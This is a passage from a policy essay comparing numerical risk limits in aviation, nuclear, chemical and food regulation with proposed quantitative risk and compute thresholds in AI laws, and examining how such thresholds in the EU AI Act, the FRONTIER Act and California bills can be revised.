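American aviation rules require that a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems be "extremely improbable" and that no single failure cause a catastrophic one. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advisory circular *AC 25.1309-1B* defines "extremely improbable" as not expected to happen during the entire operating life of all aircraft of that type. In calculations, this means a probability on the order of 10^-9 per flight hour or less. The limits are looser for less severe failures, and one that could kill or seriously injure a few passengers must have a probability of around 10^-7 per flight hour or less.

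The number comes from Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave all the systems on an aircraft a combined allowance of 10^-7. Adding up every hazard would have been impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

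10^-6 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10^-9 per flight hour

At least two of these three inputs were round guesses. The FAA has kept the result because aircraft certified this way have proved acceptably safe in service, which is a better justification than the original arithmetic.

Engineers multiply the failure rates of an aircraft's parts rather than test the aircraft for a billion hours, which would take a single plane about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Suppose two independent actuators can each move a control surface, and each has a 1-in-100,000 chance of failing in a given hour. The probability that both fail in the same hour is 10^-5 × 10^-5 = 10^-10, which is within the limit. The industry can estimate rates like 10^-5 because it has decades of data on failures of pumps, valves and actuators.

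The multiplication works only if the failures are independent. If a careless repair disables both actuators once in 10 million flight hours, the real rate is at least 10^-7, a hundred times the limit. Engineers therefore have to look separately for common causes, and also for faults that nobody notices until a second one occurs. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a revision of the binding rules, tightened the requirements because the old ones could allow a hidden fault that left an aircraft one failure away from an accident. Under the guidance, an acceptable approach is to keep a hidden fault's hourly rate, multiplied by the hours it could go unnoticed, to no more than 1 in 1,000. A backup that fails unseen once in 100,000 hours then needs a check at least every 100 hours.

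Under the circular, meeting 10^-9 on paper isn't enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The FAA doesn't consider it feasible to put probabilities on mistakes by crews or mechanics. Where a system is too complex to test exhaustively, the applicant can rely on a disciplined development process to catch design errors. The circular's definition of outside events excludes sabotage. Frontier AI combines these difficulties, since its developers worry about deliberate misuse of software that nobody can test exhaustively.

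Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software acting on one faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter such a fault, so it rated the failure as less than catastrophic. The strictest probability limit covered only catastrophic failures and therefore did not apply.

### Reactors and the people who live near them

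In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted safety goals, one of which is that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' existing risk of dying in an accident. Americans' yearly risk of accidental death was then about 5 in 10,000, so the limit was about 5 × 10^-7 a year. This is a clever way to set a limit because it is based on risks that people already live with and doesn't require anyone to price a life.

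A utility can't directly measure its neighbours' extra risk of death, so the Commission's staff look at core damage, which comes earlier in the chain of events, and aim for no more than about one occurrence in 10,000 reactor-years. The goals are policy, so a plant that misses one hasn't automatically broken the law. The Commission uses them mainly to judge whether to impose new requirements on plants in general.

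The core-damage figure comes from a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that multiplies the likelihoods of the steps that lead to an accident. In an invented example, a plant loses outside power once every 30 years, its backup generators all fail to start one time in 1,000, and engineers fail to restore power soon enough in one case out of ten. The estimated frequency of core damage is then 1/30 × 1/1,000 × 1/10, or about 3 × 10^-6 a year. Utilities have good records for the first two steps, but the third depends partly on how people behave under stress.

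Experience is only a rough check on the total. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years, and the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima had badly damaged five cores. That is a rate of one core per 3,000 reactor-years, about three times the American figure. The comparison is unfair to American plants, since Chernobyl's design could not have got a US licence. But three of the five cores were at Fukushima, where a single tsunami knocked out the backup power for several reactors. Multiplying probabilities understates the risk when failures share a common cause like this. The Commission's goals also left out sabotage.

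British regulators use two limits instead of one. If a risk falls between them, the operator must keep reducing it until the cost of going further is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Koessler and colleagues trace the approach to the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which uses the words "reasonably practicable" but gives no probability.

Suppose 1,000 people live near a plant and each has a yearly risk of death of 2 × 10^-5 from it. A new safety system would halve that risk and so prevent 0.01 deaths a year, or 0.4 over 40 years. If the regulator values each death prevented at £2 million, the benefit is £800,000. The operator would have to buy the system at £1 million, because that isn't grossly disproportionate to the benefit, but could refuse at £50 million. At prices in between, the operator and regulator would argue over what counts as gross disproportion. Critics call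 the principle vague and say it can lead to harmful risk aversion. It still has an advantage over the test in the FRONTIER Act, because its upper limit on risk applies however useful the plant is.

### The Dutch number

The Netherlands wrote its limit into binding law in 2004, four years after an explosion at a fireworks depot killed 23 people in Enschede. The limit protects homes, schools and hospitals near sites that handle dangerous substances. A person standing unprotected at the spot all year must have no more than a one in a million chance of dying in an accident at the site. A council can't approve new houses where the risk is higher, or a new plant that would raise the risk at existing houses above the limit. The Dutch government kept the same number when it moved the limit into a new environmental decree in 2024.

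A limit this small is enforceable because the government also prescribes the calculation. Companies must use a specified computer program and an official manual of failure rates. The manual puts the chance that a pressurised tank suddenly bursts at 5 × 10^-7 a year. If a burst would kill a person at a nearby house half the time, one tank adds 2.5 × 10^-7 to the risk there. Four such tanks would bring the risk exactly to the limit and a fifth would exceed it. (A real calculation would include leaks, wind and much else.)

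Competent analysts can reach very different answers when no method is prescribed. Around 2000, seven teams in a European project called ASSURANCE analysed the same ammonia plant, and their estimates of how often particular accidents would happen sometimes differed by orders of magnitude. The Dutch method makes the answer reproducible, but the tank figure may still be wrong because it rests on old industrial data and a good deal of judgement.

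For accidents that could kill many people at once, the 2004 decree set only guide values: 10^-5 a year for ten deaths, 10^-7 for 100 and 10^-9 for 1,000. Local authorities could exceed these values if they justified the decision. Such accidents are the closest match to "catastrophic risk" in the AI laws, and even the country that wrote a probability limit into law left the limits on them to political judgement.

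Regulators elsewhere disagree widely on those figures. Many use one in a million a year for the death of an individual, often because they copied it from one another. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite found limits from 10^-6 to 10^-11 a year, a 100,000-fold range. Legislators therefore have no single agreed limit on catastrophic risk to borrow from other industries.

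### When the limit is zero

A legislature can avoid choosing a probability by allowing no risk. The US Congress did this in 1958 with the Delaney Clause, which barred any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, whatever the dose. Congress later extended the rule to colourings, and the rule also came to cover some pesticide residues in processed food.

In 1958 chemists generally measured residues in parts per million. A sauce containing one part per billion of a carcinogenic pesticide was lawful in practice, because nobody would find the pesticide. Within a few decades laboratories could detect parts per billion or less, and the same sauce became unlawful though it was no more dangerous.

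Regulators tried to interpret the clause as allowing very small risks. In the 1980s the Food and Drug Administration wanted to allow a colouring called Orange No. 17, which it estimated posed a lifetime cancer risk of at most 1 in 19 billion. A federal appeals court ruled against the agency in 1987 because Congress had left no exception for trivial risks. In 1992 another court stopped the Environmental Protection Agency from making a similar exception for pesticides. Congress took pesticide residues out of the clause in 1996 and required "a reasonable certainty" of no harm instead.

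The rest of the clause remains in force. In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration used it to withdraw approval for Red No. 3 in food because the dye causes cancer in male rats, though the agency said the mechanism doesn't occur in humans. A law that banned every AI model with "any" ability to help with a weapon would cause similar problems over time, since better testing would keep finding traces of the ability in models that people had used for years.

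### When the limit is "significant"

The US Supreme Court pushed a regulator in the opposite direction in 1980. Benzene, an industrial solvent, causes leukaemia. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the permitted level in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It reasoned that no level of a carcinogen was known to be safe, so it should require the lowest level industry could feasibly achieve. It didn't estimate how many lives the change would save.

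The Court struck down the new limit. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four justices, held that OSHA first had to show a "significant" risk at the existing level. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly wasn't significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant. He added that the requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket".

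OSHA has used a judge's example, one death per thousand workers over a 45-year working life, as a benchmark ever since. In 1987 it reissued the benzene limit, this time with a risk assessment, and estimated 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers at the old limit and 10 at the new one. These figures supported what OSHA had wanted to do in 1978, but because it had no estimate then, workers remained under the higher limit for nine more years.

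The ruling interprets a workplace-safety statute and doesn't bind a court reading an AI law. But the term "material risk" raises a similar question. If a regulator restricted a model because a catastrophe was possible, the developer would ask how probable it was, and OSHA's experience suggests the regulator should have an answer ready.

### What an AI risk model can estimate

Such an estimate is hard to produce for AI, so Koessler and colleagues would use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. A regulator or company first chooses a tolerable risk, then works out how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and then looks for the level of ability at which the risk becomes too high. This sets limits on hacking and biology abilities using the same scale of risk. It also makes a company choose how much risk is acceptable before it sees the estimate.

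They also set out the case against such limits. AI has few past incidents to learn from, the same model can serve thousands of purposes, and people disagree about how to weigh lives against benefits. A binding threshold would also give companies a reason to produce low estimates. One precaution they mention is to have separate assessors each judge one stage of a biological attack, so that nobody can steer the overall estimate.

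*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that developers' own thresholds still lack the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. SaferAI, a French non-profit, has made the most detailed attempt to supply them. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) multiply four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. They estimate each quantity first for attacks without AI and then for attacks with it. Because data on harm from AI are scarce, they ask experts for ranges, then combine the ranges by simulation. Nuclear engineers also use expert judgement where records are missing, but they have far more records.

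Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Nine of the 43 security specialists they invited accepted, and each gave 50 estimates per round for ransomware attacks on smaller companies. The specialists disagreed most about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, and these disagreements grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. One specialist gave a figure with AI that was a third of the figure without it, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline.

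For the other eight kinds of attack, the researchers used an AI model playing five different experts. On the ransomware case, where they could compare the two, the human specialists sometimes predicted an increase in risk more than ten times as large as the AI model did. The results suggested that current AI raised the expected damage in seven of the nine cases. The apparent fall in the other two arose partly because the AI estimators gave narrower ranges than the baseline had. Murray and colleagues rightly advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Their work is more useful for showing where experts disagree, since a critic can dispute one input without rejecting the whole model.

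It also went out of date quickly. One of the two hacking tests that the model used to measure AI's ability was 55% solved in late 2025. By July 2026 the best score was about 93%, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) rejected the test as too easy to be informative.

Anterola and colleagues made their own estimate of the harm from a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview. They started from worldwide cybercrime losses and defence costs of $500 billion a year, though the figure could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculated that such a model would add about $68 billion of harm a year if anyone could use it through a public service. To reduce that to $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective use of the model to about 1.5% of what open public access allows.

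The researchers stress that these figures are illustrative. They chose many of the inputs themselves and did not count AI's help to defenders. Nearly three-quarters of the $68 billion comes from phishing and other common attacks, where defenders probably benefit most from AI. The $1 billion figure in the state laws refers to one incident, while the estimate is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes. The estimate could therefore be accurate even if no single attack met the legal definition of a catastrophe.

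The paper gives no total for biology because the researchers found the evidence too thin for a defensible number. An attacker has to choose an agent, obtain it, perhaps modify it, prepare it, release it and avoid detection, and the later steps lack accepted tests. A language model may help a great deal with the planning but little with the laboratory work. If any essential step stays very unlikely, so does the whole attack. But an attacker who can't buy a pathogen may be able to isolate one from the environment, so an assessor who considers only one route will underestimate the risk.

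Surveys can produce a number where models can't. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts, and the panel put the chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 above 10% for 18 of 24 AI risks. Spread evenly, 10% over five years is about 2% a year, far above what the regulators in the table would accept. However, the survey's examples of a catastrophe included a million deaths but also a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which cybercrime may already exceed every year. The figure also covers AI as a whole, so an auditor couldn't use it to pass or fail one developer's model.

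### Fifty attempts a year

Suppose a law capped the yearly risk of a successful mass-casualty attack with a developer's model at 10^-3, or one in a thousand. An assessor estimates that people will make 50 serious attempts a year. The experts put the chance that any one attempt succeeds somewhere between one in a million and one in 10,000. For probabilities this small, the yearly risk is close to the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of success:

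50 × 10^-6 = 5 × 10^-5

50 × 10^-4 = 5 × 10^-3

At the low end of the range, the model's risk is one-twentieth of the legal limit, and at the high end it is five times the limit. A range this wide would not be unusual, given how far the experts disagreed even about ransomware, a common crime.

The assessor could take the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale, 10^-5, which gives a yearly risk of 5 × 10^-4, and the model passes. Or the assessor could treat each order of magnitude in the range as equally likely and take the average, about 2.15 × 10^-5. The yearly risk is then 1.1 × 10^-3 and the model fails. Both methods are defensible and use the same evidence, so a law that sets a numerical limit would also have to specify the method.

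Waiting for evidence wouldn't help much, because the chance of ten years without a successful attack would be 95% at the top of the range and 99.95% at the bottom. For the same reason, a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that an IVO is careful.

The law would also have to say whether the limit applies to each kind of attack or to all of them combined. A developer might report four separate kinds of attack at 4 × 10^-4 each, all below the limit, although together they come to 1.6 × 10^-3. American launch regulators dealt with this problem by replacing separate limits of 30 in a million for each of three rocket hazards (debris, toxic release and blast) with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined.

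Subtracting the baseline risk can also change whether a model passes. If attackers would succeed once in 100,000 attempts without the model and 2.5 times in 100,000 with it, the total yearly risk is 1.25 × 10^-3, which is above the limit, but the increase due to the model is 7.5 × 10^-4, which is below it. Koessler and colleagues generally favour counting the increase where AI worsens an existing danger, and expressing it in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Counting the increase is reasonable for judging one developer, but if three developers each added 7.5 × 10^-4, all three would pass even though the combined increase was more than twice the limit.

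Even if a limit can't be used to decide whether to release a model, crossing it could still trigger a milder duty. Koessler and colleagues suggest that exceeding a risk threshold might require a developer to notify its board or the regulator, or to carry out deeper tests involving outsiders. A law could apply that duty whenever the top of the estimated range crossed the limit, and require the developer to report the number of attempts and the chance of success separately. An auditor could check whether the developer had left out the experts who gave the highest figures, but couldn't confirm that one attempt in 100,000 succeeds.

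## How thresholds and annexes are revised after enactment

Any number in an AI law will probably be out of date within a few years, so the law has to specify who may change it, how fast and in which direction. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission amend most of its annexes, and its compute threshold, without new legislation. The federal FRONTIER Act would let an official raise, but not lower, the thresholds that determine which developers it covers. California's SB 53 has an agency recommend changes and leaves the decision to the legislature.

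### What the Commission can change without a new act

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets Parliament and the Council give the Commission power to supplement or amend only the "non-essential elements" of a law through delegated acts. The Treaty doesn't define the phrase. In a 2012 case about a similar power, the Court of Justice treated rules as essential if making them requires political choices that belong to the legislature. It annulled measures on patrolling sea borders partly because they let guards search ships and take the people on board to a non-EU country.

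The AI Act gives the Commission these powers:

| Article | What the Commission may change | Main condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2(13) | Which AI Act duties give way to a product's own safety law | No lower overall protection; due by 2 August 2027 |
| 6(6)–(7) | The grounds on which a listed system escapes the high-risk rules | Concrete and reliable evidence; no lower overall protection |
| 7(1) and (3) | The uses listed in Annex III | A new use must be at least as risky as those already there; a removal must not lower overall protection |
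| 11(3) | Annex IV, on technical documentation | Technical progress |
| 30(2) | Annex XIV, the codes for notified bodies' areas of competence | Technical progress or new evidence |
| 43(5) | Annexes VI and VII, the assessment procedures | Technical progress |
| 43(6) | Which Annex III uses need an outside assessor | How well self-assessment works; whether there are enough notified bodies |
| 47(5) | Annex V, the declaration of conformity | Technical progress |
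| 51(3) | The compute threshold, and added benchmarks | Keeping up with the state of the art |
| 52(4) | Annex XIII, the criteria for designating models | Technological developments |
| 53(5)–(6) | Annexes XI and XII, documentation for general-purpose models | Comparable documentation; technological developments |

Under Article 7, the Commission can add a use to Annex III only if it fits one of the eight existing headings. It could probably add home insurance, since life and health insurance are already listed under essential services. AI companions don't fit any of them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Act's Advisory Forum discussed companions in November as a possible subject for its advice. If the Forum wanted all companions treated as high-risk, the Commission would have to ask Parliament and the Council for a new heading.

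Article 43(6) matters most for audits, because the Commission could use it to end self-assessment of hiring tools. The Commission can now also add the missing code for such tools to Annex XIV. Two delegated acts could create the outside check that the legislature left out in 2024. A vendor would surely argue in court that such a change is a political choice, but the legislature explicitly granted the power, which would help the Commission's case.

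### How a delegated act becomes law

To change the compute threshold, the Commission would first consult experts from the member states and normally publish a draft for four weeks of public comment. It would then adopt the act and notify Parliament and the Council, which have three months to object. Either can extend that period by three months. Either can also block the act alone, Parliament by a majority of all its members and the Council by a qualified majority. Neither can amend the act, so the Commission would have to start again if either objected.

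Objections are rare, but in 2019 the Council rejected a delegated act on communication between vehicles after many governments complained that it favoured a Wi-Fi technology over newer mobile networks.

Parliament or the Council can also revoke a delegated power at any time. Under the amended Article 97 (EUR-Lex), the original powers last for five years from August 2024, and the two new ones, in Articles 2(13) and 30(2), last for five years from July 2026. Each renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal.

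### A threshold that hasn't moved

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted the Commission to raise the compute threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, was among the experts who supported revising the threshold and letting companies rebut a model's classification as systemic. The Commission planned to brief governments in September 2025.

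LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year and "de-prioritised" work on the criteria for systemic risk. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reports that in April the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the coming months. Uuk's account of the 18 November meeting of the AI Board, where national governments discuss the Act with the Commission, mentions no revision. There is no sign that the Commission had used any of the powers in the table by then.

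The full legislature was quicker. The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, a little over eight months later. Besides postponing the high-risk duties, Parliament and the Council made two changes that the Commission could not have made by delegated act: they banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent, and they moved machinery into the part of Annex I where most of the Act doesn't apply directly.

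The 2 August start date put pressure on legislators to finish. No such deadline applies to the compute threshold, and a fast procedure can't resolve the disagreement about whether it should rise or fall.

### Raising a threshold but never lowering it

The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would allow the thresholds for compute, revenue and AI spending to be raised but not lowered. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise them by regulation, after public notice and comment. At least every two years, the Under Secretary would have to review them, decide whether an increase was warranted and publish the reasons. An increase would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication of the final rule and would apply only to duties arising from then on, so a developer would still have to complete any audit it already owed.

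The bill also requires the Under Secretary to set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and leaves out the rest, taking into account better algorithms and hardware, development costs and inflation. Inflation is a good reason to raise the revenue and spending thresholds. But better algorithms let a developer build an equally dangerous model with less compute, so the Under Secretary might need to lower a threshold and have no power to do so.

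Ho and colleagues' estimate, that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, shows how large the gap could become. After two years, a model that once took 10^26 FLOP would take:

10^26 × (1/2)^(24/8) = 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP

That is an eighth of the bill's threshold. The developer might still be covered because of a larger model, but a company that made only the cheaper model would not be covered.

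The Under Secretary would have more freedom over the content of the duties. The bill requires a yearly review of the minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, and the Under Secretary could make them stricter or looser. Only Congress could extend the duties to smaller companies.

### California's advice and criteria

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions of frontier models and developers. The department must consider, among other things, whether a company can tell before training if the law will cover it and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Both are sensible criteria, and compute meets them better than test scores do. But only the legislature can act on the recommendations, and the law doesn't require it to respond.

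The agency that will designate auditors under SB 813 can revise its own criteria. The text on GovBuddy requires it to review the criteria "regularly" to reflect new technology, industry standards and best practices, but sets no interval. Engineers from AI companies who sit in the agency's working groups will advise on revisions as well as the first version. They will know when a testing method has stopped working, but their employers will benefit if the agency is slow to replace it.

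### What American courts allow

Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress can't hand its legislative power to an agency, but it can give an agency broad authority if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency's decisions. The Supreme Court has not struck down a federal statute for lacking such a principle since 1935, although several justices want a stricter test.

In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law under which the Federal Communications Commission sets charges on telephone companies to subsidise service in poor and rural areas. The law requires the commission to collect a "sufficient" amount, which the Court read as both a minimum and a maximum. The FRONTIER Act also limits the Under Secretary in both directions, with an instruction to cover dangerous developers and leave out others. The Under Secretary's power over thresholds would therefore probably survive a similar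 challenge.

Disputes about the bill's wording would be riskier for the government. For 40 years, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, a practice known as *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended it in June 2024 in *Loper Bright*. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may find an agency's expertise persuasive. If Congress has expressly given the agency discretion, judges check that the agency stayed within the limits of that discretion and gave good reasons.

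The bill, for example, doesn't make clear whether a company that adapts somebody else's open model must count the original developer's compute towards its own total. If the Under Secretary decided that it must, a court could disagree and give the ruling no deference. But if the Under Secretary raised the threshold to 3 × 10^26 FLOP after a proper review, the court would be much less likely to substitute its own number. After *Loper Bright*, a drafter who wants an agency to fill a gap should therefore say so in the statute.

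Congress also can't give itself the veto that European legislators have over delegated acts. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that one chamber can't cancel an executive decision alone. To overturn a regulation, both chambers must pass a measure, and the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto. This is a serious argument for one-way powers in America, because Congress has no easy way to stop an official who lowers a threshold too far.

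### Adopting a standard before it exists

A legislature can avoid updating a technical rule by requiring compliance with the latest edition of a private standard, so that each new edition automatically becomes law. This would be attractive for AI testing, but it lets a private body change people's legal rights without a vote or a government decision.

In 1996, Pennsylvania passed a workers' compensation statute that required doctors to measure an injured worker's impairment using the "most recent edition" of the American Medical Association's guides. Workers rated below 50% could lose full disability status and have their benefits limited to 500 weeks. Mary Ann Protz was rated at 10% under the sixth edition, which was published years after the legislature wrote the law. In 2017, the state's Supreme Court struck down the provision because the association could change the formula however and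 whenever it liked. The legislature then named the sixth edition in the statute and lowered the threshold to 35%.

An AI law that banned models scoring above 50% on "the latest version" of a private benchmark would have the same problem. The benchmark's publisher could push a lawful model over the limit by making the questions easier.

Federal agencies and the EU avoid this by citing particular editions. The American toy-safety law is easier to defend than Pennsylvania's rule because the Consumer Product Safety Commission can veto new editions. In the telephone case, the Supreme Court likewise allowed a private company to calculate the charges because the public commission kept the final decision.

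The audit laws use a vaguer form of automatic adoption. The Illinois auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and California's AB 1405 refers to "widely recognized industry standards". Neither phrase specifies an edition or a publisher, so the required methods can change as better ones appear. But an auditor and a regulator may disagree about when a new method became accepted, and a court would have to settle the dispute.

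### A list that governments can tighten in months

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, has one of the most successful revision procedures in international law. Its annexes list harmful chemicals and give each an ozone-depleting potential, which lets governments add different chemicals together. If a country uses 100 tonnes of CFC-11, with a potential of 1.0, and 50 tonnes of CFC-113, with a potential of 0.8, its total is:

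100 × 1.0 + 50 × 0.8 = 140

Governments can change these potentials, or the timetable for phasing out a listed chemical, through an "adjustment". They must circulate a proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. If they can't reach consensus, they can adopt it by a two-thirds majority that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. The adjustment binds every party six months after formal notice, without national ratification.

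The original treaty required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. An adjustment in 1990 required them to stop by 2000, and another in 1992 brought the date forward to 1996. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only countries that ratify it. Governments agreed in 2016 to add HFCs, a group of coolants that warm the climate, but the United States didn't ratify that amendment until 2022.

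The fast procedure works because governments had already settled the main political question by agreeing to use less of the listed chemicals, so later meetings mostly decided how much less and how soon. It also helped that scientific and technical panels report at least every four years, that a small number of companies made most of the chemicals, and that substitutes became available. A fund helped developing countries pay for the change.

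Annex III of the AI Act similarly makes it quicker to change entries under existing headings than to add a heading. The comparison fits the compute threshold less well. Scientists occasionally revise a chemical's ozone-depleting potential, but a tonne of CFC-11 does about as much damage as it did in 1987. By Ho and colleagues' central estimate, one FLOP achieves as much as nearly three did a year earlier. Governments also haven't agreed whether they want the threshold to cover fewer models or more.

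### How long revisions take

| Revision | Starting point | Took effect | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU limits on lead in toys | New scientific estimate, March 2010 | October 2018 | 8½ years |
| Faster phase-out of HCFCs under the Montreal Protocol | Proposals, March 2007 | May 2008 | 14 months |
| EU delegated act on platform audits | Public draft, May 2023 | February 2024 | 9 months |
| Digital Omnibus on AI | Commission proposal, November 2025 | July 2026 | 8 months |
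| 2023 edition of the American toy standard | Notice to the safety commission, October 2023 | April 2024 | 6 months |

The table is only a rough comparison because the periods are measured from different starting points. The time for the lead limits includes the years officials spent debating what to do with the science, while the toy standard's six months exclude the committee's drafting. American regulations can take even longer. The 16 federal rules that the Government Accountability Office examined in 2009 had taken about four years on average, ranging from one year to nearly 14.

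In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests, models first succeeded on a small network eight months before they repeatedly succeeded on the hardest one. A regulator that began even a six-month revision after the first result would have finished only shortly before the second. Such delays are tolerable for a threshold that decides which companies the law covers, since a company covered late can still be audited. They are much worse for a named test that decides whether a model is safe to release.

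### Who benefits from a flexible number

Developers need some predictability because they plan large training runs months or years ahead. A company that chose 9 × 10^25 FLOP to stay below a threshold could reasonably complain if an official lowered the threshold to 5 × 10^25 halfway through training. One-way powers, which let an agency raise a threshold but not lower it, remove that risk. They also stop the agency from gradually extending the law to start-ups that Congress intended to leave alone.

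Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it, which would affect lobbying. At every review, a developer near the threshold could try to win an exemption, while supporters of wider coverage could at best keep the threshold where it was. A mistaken increase would also be hard to correct, because the Under Secretary couldn't reverse it and companies that benefited would lobby Congress to leave it alone.

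American export controls on fast computers show how quickly a numeric threshold can become outdated. In 1997 Congress required exporters to notify the government before sending computers capable of more than 2,000 million theoretical operations per second to countries such as China and Russia. The president could change the threshold, but only after reporting to Congress and waiting 180 days. In 1999 Apple was selling a desktop computer that exceeded the threshold. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in 2000, and by 2002 the threshold had risen to 190,000 million, 95 times the original.

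Much of that increase was unavoidable, because controlling ordinary office computers would have been pointless. Still, the Government Accountability Office criticised the executive branch for not properly assessing how the increases affected national security. Officials had good evidence about which computers were on sale, but much less about what a foreign military could do with them. An AI regulator could easily make the same mistake, since companies will readily supply figures on the cost of compliance.

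Too much flexibility is also risky, because a new president can revoke a threshold set by executive order. The 2023 executive order on AI let the Secretary of Commerce update its compute threshold without asking Congress. The threshold never changed, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

A formula would be better than discretion for adjusting revenue and spending thresholds. Congress set the main threshold for reporting large mergers at $50 million in 2000 and required yearly adjustments for economic growth from 2005. The threshold had reached $126.4 million by 2025, and companies could roughly predict each change. The FRONTIER Act could index its dollar thresholds the same way, which would leave less to lobby about.

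Compute has no comparable index, so revising the compute threshold requires judgement. I think the Under Secretary should be able to lower it as well as raise it, with the lower figure applying only to training runs that start at least a year after the final rule, so that developers can finish the runs they had already planned. The bill's separate revenue and spending tests would still protect small firms, so the worst result of lowering the threshold too far would be some unnecessary audits of companies that had spent at least $1 billion on AI.
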